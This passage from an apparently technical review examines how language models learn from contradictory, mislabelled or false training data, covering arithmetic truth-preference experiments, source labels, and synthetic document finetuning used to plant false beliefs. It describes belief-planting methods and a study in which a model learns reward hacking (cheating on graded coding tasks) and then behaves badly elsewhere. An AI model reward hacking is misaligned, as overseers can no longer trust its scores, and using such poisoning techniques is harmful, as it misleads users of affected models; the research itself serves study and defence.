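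Understood this way, the two explanations are compatible. A model that represents reliable and unreliable documents differently will tend to produce different gradients from them. For a single weight matrix and one position in each text, the dot product of the two gradients is (δ · δ′)(h · h′), so when the error signals δ and δ′ point in similar directions, the gradients are more aligned if the activations h and h′ overlap more. The inferred source would explain what the model distinguishes, and gradient alignment would explain how that distinction affects later answers. The disagreement is over whether the noise from small batches is needed to produce the difference, or whether ordinary pressure to predict well is enough.

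Researchers could also test whether a source's reliability affects how the model stores a claim or how it uses the claim when answering. After stage two, they could train the model on new aliases whose "asdfgh" definitions now match their questions, without mentioning qwe again. If the model had stored the claim about Curie but was not using it, its answers about qwe should improve as the source's record improved. If the claim had never reached the weights that the model uses to answer questions, the better record should not improve those answers.

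## How conflicting claims are settled when no source is given

Much of the text that models train on gives little indication of its source. To judge how much a source's name or record matters, researchers first need to know how a model handles contradictory documents that include neither.

The training loss suggests a starting point. Suppose 100 otherwise similar documents give a person's birthplace, and 70 of them name Lyon while 30 name Nice. If a model gives Lyon the probability p and Nice the rest, its average loss on the birthplace is

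−0.7 log p − 0.3 log (1 − p)

If 70% of the documents name Lyon and the rest name one other city, a model's average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when it gives Lyon a probability of 0.7. A model that was 99% sure of Lyon would have an average loss of about 1.39, even if Lyon were the correct answer. So a model that only follows its training objective should match the frequencies in its data. Any preference for truth would have to show up as a probability for the right answer that is higher than its share of the documents.

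### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference by training small models from scratch on mathematics. His main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, both unlabeled. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 2x + 11. In another, they all followed a consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c.

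When errors are random, a test that compares the right answer with a single wrong answer from the corpus exaggerates any preference for truth. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong will give the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then always the more probable of the two, with 50/55 (about 91%) of their combined probability, even though the model gives truth and error the same total weight. With N equally likely wrong answers, the right answer's share is N/(N + 1).

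Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that his error-generating program could have produced. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability. When the right answer was compared with only the wrong answer in the corpus, it had 77.6% of the probability and was the more likely of the two in 87.4% of problems. These simpler measures overstated the right answer's advantage over the 50% baseline by a factor of three to four.

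The three smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million weights, showed no preference for the truth on this corpus. They scored below 50%, but a model that has not learned the arithmetic also scores low, so these scores don't show that the models favored errors. Krestnikov built another corpus in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. On that corpus, a preference for the truth appeared at 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

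### Errors that follow a rule

The advantage disappeared when the wrong solutions followed a consistent rule. In the main corpus, models assigned the right answer between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on their size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter and therefore easier to predict. In the corpus where each problem appeared once, the model with 86 million weights assigned the right answer 50.1%.

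He then tested whether it matters that a model can predict which error will appear. In these problems, the wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset chosen by a selector. The easiest selector to learn was the last digit of one number in the problem, which picked an offset from a list of ten. The hardest used all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it, although it was just as deterministic. The table shows the right answer's share of the probability on new problems. Every row except the one for a single false rule is scored against the same set of possible wrong answers.

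| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Offset set by one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Offset set by two digits | 49.2% | Not tested |
| Offset set by all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The right answer did worse when the model could learn which error to expect, but this does not prove that the models came to favor the false system. At 474 million weights, the right answer still had 65.1% when compared only with the wrong answer that the one-digit selector picked, and Krestnikov could not rule out that the models had simply become less confident in the correct arithmetic. The results at 3.08 billion weights also come from only two runs each. The small advantage over random errors may depend on the network's design,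 since it was barely visible in an older design about the same size as the smallest model in this test.

Models did favor the right answer over one consistent falsehood, in a separate set of experiments with a differently constructed false rule. The right answer had 62.6% of the probability in the model with 3.5 million weights and 55.6% in the model with 86 million. It would therefore be too strong to say that models never resist a consistent error, though Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule made the difference.

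The original explanation for the preference for truth was compression. Correct mathematics follows a compact set of rules, while random errors have to be stored one at a time, so a model with limited capacity might favor the truth because it takes less room. If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. One experiment tested this by drawing the errors from up to ten false rules, assigned to problems at random. With ten rules, the right answer beat the wrong one in the corpus about 90% of the time, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But when the right answer was compared with all possible wrong answers, its share fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. The same problem appeared in a second experiment, in which the false rule needed more and more stored numbers.

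The paper's November 2026 version withdraws this evidence and treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work. It also withdraws the claims that consistent errors beat the truth and that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

### Why scattered errors can wash out

Random errors may do little harm even to a model with no preference for truth, because the probability of error is spread over many different wrong answers. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on problems that each appeared with one correct solution and four randomly wrong ones. The models gave the right answer a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected if they had matched its frequency in the training data. There were about eight possible wrong answers on average, so each had a probability of roughly 8%. A model that gives its most likely answer can therefore be right even when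 four-fifths of the solutions it trained on were wrong.

When wrong solutions all follow the same false rule, a model concentrates probability on one wrong answer instead of spreading it over many. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Consistent errors also reduced the accuracy of what the models wrote more than random errors did. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the 86-million-weight model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

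A misprinted birth year on one web page is a scattered error, but if fifty other pages copy it, it has the same effect as a consistent one. Knowing the sources' track records would not necessarily help, because models seem to learn which sources or styles to favor from agreement between pages, and pages that repeat the same falsehoods agree with one another.

Some kinds of random error don't average out during training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes Havrilla and Iyer's earlier finding that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are very sensitive to logical errors that spoil every later step. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple logical functions with random errors in the inputs instead of the answers. For many functions, the networks failed to learn the true rule, even when they predicted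 the noisy data almost as well as possible.

### Contradicting what a model already knows

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested models that were already pretrained. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on documents about 52 well-established facts, each of which had one false alternative. For instance, some documents named the cheetah as the fastest animal and others named the tiger. The documents ranged in style from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false version.

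| False share of the documents | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract blurs these figures by reporting a rate above 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%. At 50%, false answers were still at most about as common as correct ones, because roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Knowledge from pretraining probably made correct answers somewhat more likely, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

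The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly stable as false documents became more common, so the models mostly moved from the correct answer to the false one without first becoming generally uncertain. Over time, their answers often changed little for long stretches and then shifted rapidly.

These conditions were much harsher than ordinary training, because the models saw hundreds of documents about each fact and no unrelated text. When the researchers asked models to justify their false answers, models from early in training gave fluent but wrong explanations, while models from after about 1,000 steps often produced repetitive fragments. The models also got much worse at commonsense reasoning. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many false pages it would take to change a commercial model's answer.

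A changed answer doesn't show that the old claim is gone, although Churina and colleagues describe the false claim as overwriting the true one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on two contradictory biographies for each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies might name different universities, for example. GPT-2 XL processes text through 48 successive layers. Up to about layer 40, it grew more confident in an answer, just as a model trained without contradictions did. In the last few layers, its confidence fell as the competing answer gained probability, which suggests that both claims had left traces in the weights.

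### Repetition and order of exposure

Experiments with larger models also show that frequency matters. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers continued training three models on 4,000 sentences and varied how often each of two candidate answers appeared with particular keywords. The models shifted towards the more frequent pairing, and showed almost no preference when both pairings were equally frequent. The effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

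Models may also fail to learn a claim unless its subject is well known. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a person or place appeared in earlier training data was the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept updated knowledge about it. Models learned updates about common subjects but soon lost much of the gain, and they barely learned updates about rare ones. But frequency does not fully determine what models learn. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times within a stretch of training and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

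When a fact changes over time, the order of the training documents affects what a model learns about it. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented people with 1,000 records each, dated from 2000 to 2024. A typical person changed employers ten times in that period. Models that saw each person's records in date order learned the latest employer and quickly forgot earlier ones. Models that saw the same records in random order learned which employer belonged to which year.

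The order of the training data affects how much the year helps the model predict a record. In date order, about 99% of consecutive records about a person agree, so the model can ignore the year and repeat what it saw last. In shuffled data, only about 20% agree, so the model needs the year to tell them apart. Zhao and Zhu calculated that knowing the year could reduce loss by at most 0.01 bits per record over a stretch of ordered training, compared with 0.69 bits when the records were shuffled. If documents have no dates, a model has no direct way to tell whether a fact changed or someone got it wrong.

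Zhao and Zhu also continued training Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with older records shuffled and recent ones in order. When questions gave no date, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Part of that gain must come from the additional training rather than the order, but a test on real web pages also suggests that order matters. Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with 6 billion weights on successive snapshots of the web. Those models had more up-to-date knowledge than models trained on shuffled pages. The models trained on shuffled pages tended to do better on older facts, perhaps because older facts are repeated more often.

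A newer claim does not always permanently replace an older one. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), researchers replaced old facts in two models, then made further updates. With a common fine-tuning method, the old fact came back in 11% of cases for a Llama model and 17% for a Qwen model. Later training also affects whether a model can still use what it learned earlier. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models could still use only 8–9% of earlier facts after training on repetitive statements of ten later facts, but 44–48% when the later training used varied examples.

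A model might settle conflicts by recency if it could tell which claim was newer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found traces of training order in a model's activations. When they retrained the model on an old set of aliases, that set moved to the recent end of the scale. Longer training on a set also pushed it in that direction, so the model may confuse a recent claim with one repeated often. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this information to choose between contradictory claims.

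### From arithmetic to news and history

The small advantage that truth had over random errors in Krestnikov's experiments may not carry over to facts such as birthplaces. A model that has learned to multiply can work out the answer to a new problem, but no rule predicts where a person was born. The true birthplace's only advantages over a false one are that more documents repeat it and that it fits what other documents say.

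How well a claim fits with the rest of the training data could matter a great deal. In one variant, Krestnikov added tasks in which a consistent false rule clashed with checks from other areas of mathematics. The smallest model then preferred the right answer in 70.9% of problems, up from 47.2%, and the 86-million-weight model did so in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. He measured this only by comparing pairs of answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Well-documented facts have many such checks, but a false account of a minor local event may contradict nothing else in the corpus.

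Krestnikov also tested real prose by replacing names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each replacement was consistent across the corpus, the models preferred the true paragraph only 46–49% of the time, so here too they failed to filter out a consistent falsehood. Random replacements gave no usable result, because a name can have thousands of possible substitutes. Even a model trained only on the true paragraphs assigned the correct name just 5.6% of the probability when it was compared with all the substitutes.

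Results for invented people may not fully transfer to real ones. Pham and colleagues tried to switch a model's answer by copying activations from a model that had seen only one of the two conflicting claims. In the most effective layer of GPT-2 XL, this worked in 21% of cases for invented people but only 9% for real people and events.

The finding about consistent errors has somewhat broader support than the preference for truth over random errors, since it held in both arithmetic and altered Wikipedia text. But Krestnikov's largest model has about 3 billion weights and the largest in *Layer of Truth* has 7 billion, so neither study shows how a much larger model would treat a false but coherent account of a news event, particularly one that conflicts with thousands of other documents.

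## Web addresses and other source labels in pretraining

Web crawlers record the address of every page they copy, so developers often know where a training document came from. They usually discard this information and train the model on the text alone. Metadata conditioning instead puts a label, such as the web address, in front of each document during training. These labels resemble the random reliability tags in the fine-tuning experiments, but they are attached to real pages, and researchers have tested them over tens of billions of tokens.

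Source labels could make a model learn faster, help it identify which sites are dense in facts worth storing, or lead it to favor one site's claims over another's when the two disagree. These effects are easy to confuse, and most of the experiments measured only the speed of learning.

### What a label spares the model

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate the idea with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, a discussion site. The two sites continue the same words differently, so a model that sees no label has to guess which one it is reading:

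p(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

Suppose the text so far looks 80% likely to come from Wikipedia and 20% likely to come from Reddit. The next word is "biologist" 60% of the time on Wikipedia and 10% of the time on Reddit. Without a source label, the best estimate of the probability of "biologist" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. With a Wikipedia label, it is 60%.

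Without source labels, a model has to learn both what text from each source is like and how to recognize a source from its first few words. A label makes recognition unnecessary, which can help or hurt depending on what the model later has to do with unlabeled text.

### Storing facts among junk

The idea that labels help a model store knowledge comes largely from a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li. They again trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, this time measuring how many bits of knowledge a model could hold per weight.

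If a person attended one of 300 equally likely universities, knowing which one is worth log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. For a model that gives the right university the probability p,

bits learned = log₂ 300 − log₂ (1/p)

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 has learned all 8.2 bits, one that gives it 1/4 has learned 6.2, and one that gives every option the same probability has learned none. A birth date adds 16.0 bits and an employer 8.0. Birth city, field of study and gender bring the total to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. A model's capacity in bits per weight is the total number of bits it has learned about everyone, including their names, divided by its number of weights.

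Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, almost regardless of their shape. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Any sentence that expresses the fact counts as an exposure, so one pass through a large corpus can provide hundreds.

Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each person appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. In some runs, the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography. The table compares capacity for the useful facts with the capacity models reached after 100 exposures and no junk.

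| Junk in the training data | Token on useful text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | The same |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | No | 100 | The same |

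The models were trained on the useful facts the same number of times with and without junk, so the junk did more than take up training time. Both kinds of biography looked alike, so each step on a junk biography probably also disturbed the weights that held useful facts. A token on the useful text could give that text different internal activations, and steps on junk would then disturb the useful facts less. The last row fits this explanation, since a model can soon memorize 1,000 people, and after that their biographies change its weights little.

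Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can detect by itself which web domains are rich in knowledge and learn from them first. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. However, the token in this experiment marked biographies that were repeated often, not ones that were more accurate. The junk biographies came from the same generator as the useful ones, contradicted nothing, and differed only in that each person appeared less often.

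### Pretraining with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document, so the model does not train on predicting the address.
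2. For the last 10%, the model trains on ordinary documents with no address, so that it also works without one.

Without the second stage, a model with 1.6 billion weights that always saw addresses in training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the questions had no addresses, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Mixing in the unlabelled 10% of documents throughout training raised the average to 56.4%, and saving them for the end raised it to 56.7%.

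MeCo reached 56.7%, a gain of one percentage point, with 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion to reach the same score, which is the basis for the headline claim that MeCo saves 33% of the data. MeCo also improved the average for models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and for models trained on two other web corpora. Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. MeCo scored higher than the ordinary model on seven of the ten tests and lower on the other three, and its loss on held-out text was no better.

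One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model reached 37.8% when trained on 80 billion more tokens. Most of the gain could therefore come from faster learning, rather than from the model learning to rely less on unreliable pages. Some of it could also be chance, since there were at most 1,000 questions and only one model of each kind.

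### Real and invented addresses at answer time

After MeCo training, an address in the prompt still affected the model's answers. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as "factquizmaster.com" for one set of science questions. These addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% but barely changed an ordinary model's results.

They also compared two real sites, using prompts without worked examples. On questions that require common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 60.9% with the address of Factmonster, a trivia site. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's output less toxic.

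These experiments show that an address influences what kind of text the model produces, but not that the model learned less from 4chan's pages than from Factmonster's. An invented address has no pages, so its effect must come from the words in it and its resemblance to real addresses. The 4chan address lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on the four tests reported, so the model still chose mostly the same answers despite the site's poor reputation.

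The meaning of an address matters less during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with its own random string, the average score was again 56.7%. A model can therefore benefit without knowing that "en.wikipedia.org" is an encyclopedia, because the label only needs to show which documents belong together, as with the reliability tags.

Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or it may just organize a large corpus better, without learning how good any group is. Their scores cannot distinguish the two. Short topic labels written by another model worked almost as well as addresses. This is some evidence for the second reason, because a topic such as "technology leader biography" reveals little about who wrote a page or whether it is accurate.

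### Which labels speed up learning

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of labels on a corpus of educational web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, and left the label empty for a random 10% of documents throughout training. A model given full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Coarse quality scores and broad topic labels gave no clear benefit.

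The advantage of training with addresses depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because their data, models and testing software differed. Full addresses still helped in their own experiments, so the benefit seems real but sensitive to the setup.

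A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores and topics could help if they were more fine-grained. The coarse quality score had only three values in this corpus, while the finer one ranged from about 25 to 50. The table shows average accuracy on the nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before each document | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
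| None | 46.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |

With either the fine quality score or the web address, the model reached the ordinary model's final accuracy after 60 billion tokens, while with free-form topics it needed 80 billion. Adding the fine score to the address brought no lasting further gain. The quality scores came from a program that imitated a language model's ratings of how educational a page was. A clear but mistaken lesson could score highly, so even this result does not concern the factual accuracy of the pages.

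Adding the same five new tokens to every document raised accuracy by 0.4 points, even though the tokens carried no information about where a document came from. This gain is hard to explain in terms of sources. The model's attention to the tokens differed between good and poor text, which suggests that it used them to help sort documents on its own. Some of the apparent benefit of labels may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from the information in the labels.

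Training loss is also a misleading measure of what a model learns from addresses. It fell faster with full addresses, but Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying. The end of an address often contains words from the page's title, so the model can predict those words without learning anything about the site.

The researchers also tried putting labels after the document and training the model to predict them. Full addresses then gave only 46.8%, though free-form topics still gave 47.3%. This fits the earlier finding that a newspaper's name shaped the model's representation of a biography only when the name came before the biography.

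### Why labels can hurt when there is little context

A user's question rarely comes with a web address, so a model trained with labels has to work out from the prompt what kind of text is appropriate. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on strings from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Their generator produced each string of final symbols by starting with a single symbol and applying five rounds of replacement.

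In each of five rounds, the generator used one of two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. A full label listed all five choices, and shorter labels listed only the first choice or the first three. Half of the training strings had labels. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a new, unlabeled string and checked whether the completed string obeyed the rules.

| Choices given by the label in training | Valid strings after 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols | After 50 symbols |
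|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The formula with Wikipedia and Reddit helps explain the result. When a string is labelled, the label already identifies the grammar, so the model is trained to continue the string but not to infer its grammar. Five symbols are then too little evidence for a model that has had less training in making that inference. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by probing the models' activations for the grammar. After five symbols, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices in the label, but did better on the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 symbols, the difference had largely disappeared.

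The drop to 0% is probably less dramatic than it looks, because one wrong symbol makes the whole string invalid, and the models' average losses in predicting the next symbol were almost identical at every position tested. The weakness appeared when a model had to write a long continuation from a short start. Still, the pattern resembles the result with web addresses, where labels helped when the prompt contained five worked examples but did almost nothing when it contained none.

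### Learning from a site and believing it

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly models improved on general tests, as did both studies led by Fan. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well models stored facts from a source that repeated them. None of these experiments included two labelled sources that contradicted each other, so they cannot show which source a model would believe.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer by studying questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They pretrained models on about 42 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without labels for each article's web address, country and continent. Then they asked each of 1,700 such questions about two countries, naming the country and continent in the prompt. They counted how often changing the country moved the model's preference towards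 the right answer for both countries.

Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion weights, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. Model size mattered far more than labels, and because each model was trained only once, part of the small gain could be chance. More importantly, both answers were correct in their own country, so the model had to learn where each claim applied and did not have to judge which newspaper was more reliable.

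A model could learn to tell sources apart very well without learning which ones to trust. Suppose an encyclopedia says that someone was born in Lyon, a forum says Nice, and the model has learned both claims with their source labels. If it follows the formula when a question has no label, it will weigh the two answers by how much the question resembles text from each site. A casually worded question reads more like the forum, so the model would favor Nice even if the forum were usually wrong.

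Labels might also do the opposite and make a source's record easier to learn. Models used newspaper names this way in the fine-tuning experiments, but nobody has shown that web addresses have this effect in pretraining.

A direct test would pretrain two models on the same documents, one with addresses and one without. The documents would include two groups of sites, one that usually agrees with the rest of the corpus and one that usually contradicts it. Both groups would publish the same number of facts and repeat them equally often. They would also make conflicting claims about people who appear nowhere else in the corpus, and researchers would ask both models about those people without giving an address. Repetition must be equal because *Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for institutions such as governments and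 newspapers, even when the prompt named the sources. If the model trained with addresses more strongly favored the sites that usually agree with the corpus, the addresses would have changed which claims the model favored as well as how fast it learned.

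## Training documents that carry warnings of falsehood

In fine-tuning experiments, marking documents as false or fictional has had little effect, and models trained on them often come to believe them anyway. This is the main evidence against the idea that models learn less from text that looks unreliable. A sentence at the top of a page that calls the whole page false should be a much stronger signal than the web address, which is only an indirect clue to reliability, and models can easily recognize such a sentence when asked about it.

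### How researchers plant a claim

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning. The version that Slocum and colleagues used starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, the description would include supporting evidence and practical consequences. A language model uses it to list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. The model then produces ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them once.

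Before training the target model, the researchers mix in ordinary web pages and begin each generated document with a short marker that they leave out of the loss. Without these two steps, the trained models tended to bring up the planted topic in unrelated conversations.

Models usually began to show belief in a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making the documents more varied had little effect when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but a large effect when the model had to use it indirectly.

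### How deeply a model believes a planted claim

A model might repeat a planted claim without relying on it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measured three properties. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to the "egregious" claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers first tested generality by giving the model tasks such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether the result fitted the false temperature or the true one. To measure robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the planted claim resembled those for true statements.

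A model given a claim in its prompt used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Claims planted through training documents mostly survived challenges, though some of the egregious ones did not. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticize a passage containing it.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a model with both true and false planted claims. These probes picked out most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that a probe's success doesn't prove the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe might be detecting quirks of the generated documents, which used words of surprise unusually often.

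A claim can also pass such tests without affecting later training the way a real belief might. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The model endorsed this view even when challenged. The researchers then rewarded it for solving coding problems on which it could cheat.

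As with insecure code, learning to cheat made the model behave badly in unrelated situations, and a prompt during training that called the cheating acceptable largely prevented this. The documents did not prevent it, and models trained on them scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that learned to cheat with neither the documents nor the prompt (0.25 to 0.36). "Belief" in these experiments therefore means a pattern of answers, and it may not determine what the model learns next.

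### What disclaimers did

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings by adding a disclaimer to the top of every generated document. The short version was one sentence identifying the document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and specified which parts were untrue.

Both disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Making the short warning more conspicuous, by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did not help. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimers and recognized that the text was false, but this ability did little to change what they learned from training on it.

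The format of the training text was not the main reason. When the researchers trained models on conversations instead of documents, a disclaimer in the user's message or the assistant's reply again reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

One change did prevent belief in every kind of claim the researchers tested. They put the false story in a system prompt (instructions at the start of a conversation) and told the model that the story was false but that it had to pretend it was true. They then trained the model on conversations in which the assistant did so. Without the system prompt, the trained model did not express the false belief. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document weakened belief but did not prevent it for every kind of claim.

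Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend makes training change the part of the model that handles role-play, not its ordinary answers. This fits the idea that models infer who is speaking, but the researchers did not trace the weight changes. Alternatively, the model may have had less to learn from the assistant's replies because it could already predict them from the false story in the system prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarized the story and had much less effect.

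An informal experiment described on an online forum suggests that the wording of a warning may matter. Plain denials had little effect, but the model believed the story less when the warning attributed it to a known fiction author or cited a credible expert who called it false. This result is very preliminary. The experiment tested a single claim, and the experimenter later agreed that much of the effect came from differences in phrasing or from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. Any mention of athletics or medals in the warning seemed to make a difference, perhaps because it identified what was false.

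### The same warnings in a prompt

Models do better with warnings in a prompt, though small ones still don't discount a distrusted source completely. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave two models with about 2 billion weights multiple-choice questions, along with a hint that someone thought a particular answer was right. They measured how far the hint changed the answer's log-odds:

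log-odds = log (p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model chooses that answer. A hint attributed to the user's dog raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. For an answer that starts at 25%, a shift of 2 would raise its probability to about 71%. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift was still about +0.44, enough to take the same answer from 25% to about 34%. Putting the hint in a mock web page and adding a warning not to trust it reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units but left it well above zero.

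A direct denial of the answer worked better. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was not correct, the log-odds fell by 3.1 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Even a small model can therefore correctly process a negation in its prompt.

### Warnings around invented facts

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested stronger warnings on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The annotated documents had these warnings both before and after the text. The paper's example is several sentences long and describes the material as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

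In the first two of four tests, the model trained for 656 steps on about 10,000 documents mixed with an equal amount of other text. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. The other two tests covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities from different fields. For each novelist or entity, the model had a separate 20-step training run on a handful of short texts.

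Penman then asked about the claims without showing the documents. An answer counted as resisting a claim only if it was coherent and treated the claim as false. Making up opening hours for the dentist's practice, for example, counted as accepting the claim. The table shows the share of answers that resisted.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
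| Documents without warnings | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Documents with warnings | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Documents without warnings, through Goggles | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The warnings made almost no difference in three tests. In the dentist test, the model did worse with the warnings, but its score without them varied widely between runs.

The low scores for the novelists and mixed entities call for some caution. Penman gives no comparable score for the model before training, and a model may answer a question about an invented novelist as if she were real even if it has never read about her. The two longer runs are better evidence because the model started out neutral and moved towards belief during training.

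### Editing the gradient instead of the text

The last row of the table shows the results of Penman's alternative, a module called Goggles that changes the gradient and leaves the documents as they are. Penman trained the model through an adapter, a small set of added weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. If g is the adapter's ordinary gradient from a document, Goggles adds a correction r, and the optimizer takes its step using

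g + r

Goggles is a set of small neural networks, one for each part of the adapter. For every token, each network computes the correction from the activations entering its part, the gradient arriving there and the adapter's current output. After training, the networks are no longer needed, and an ordinary adapter remains.

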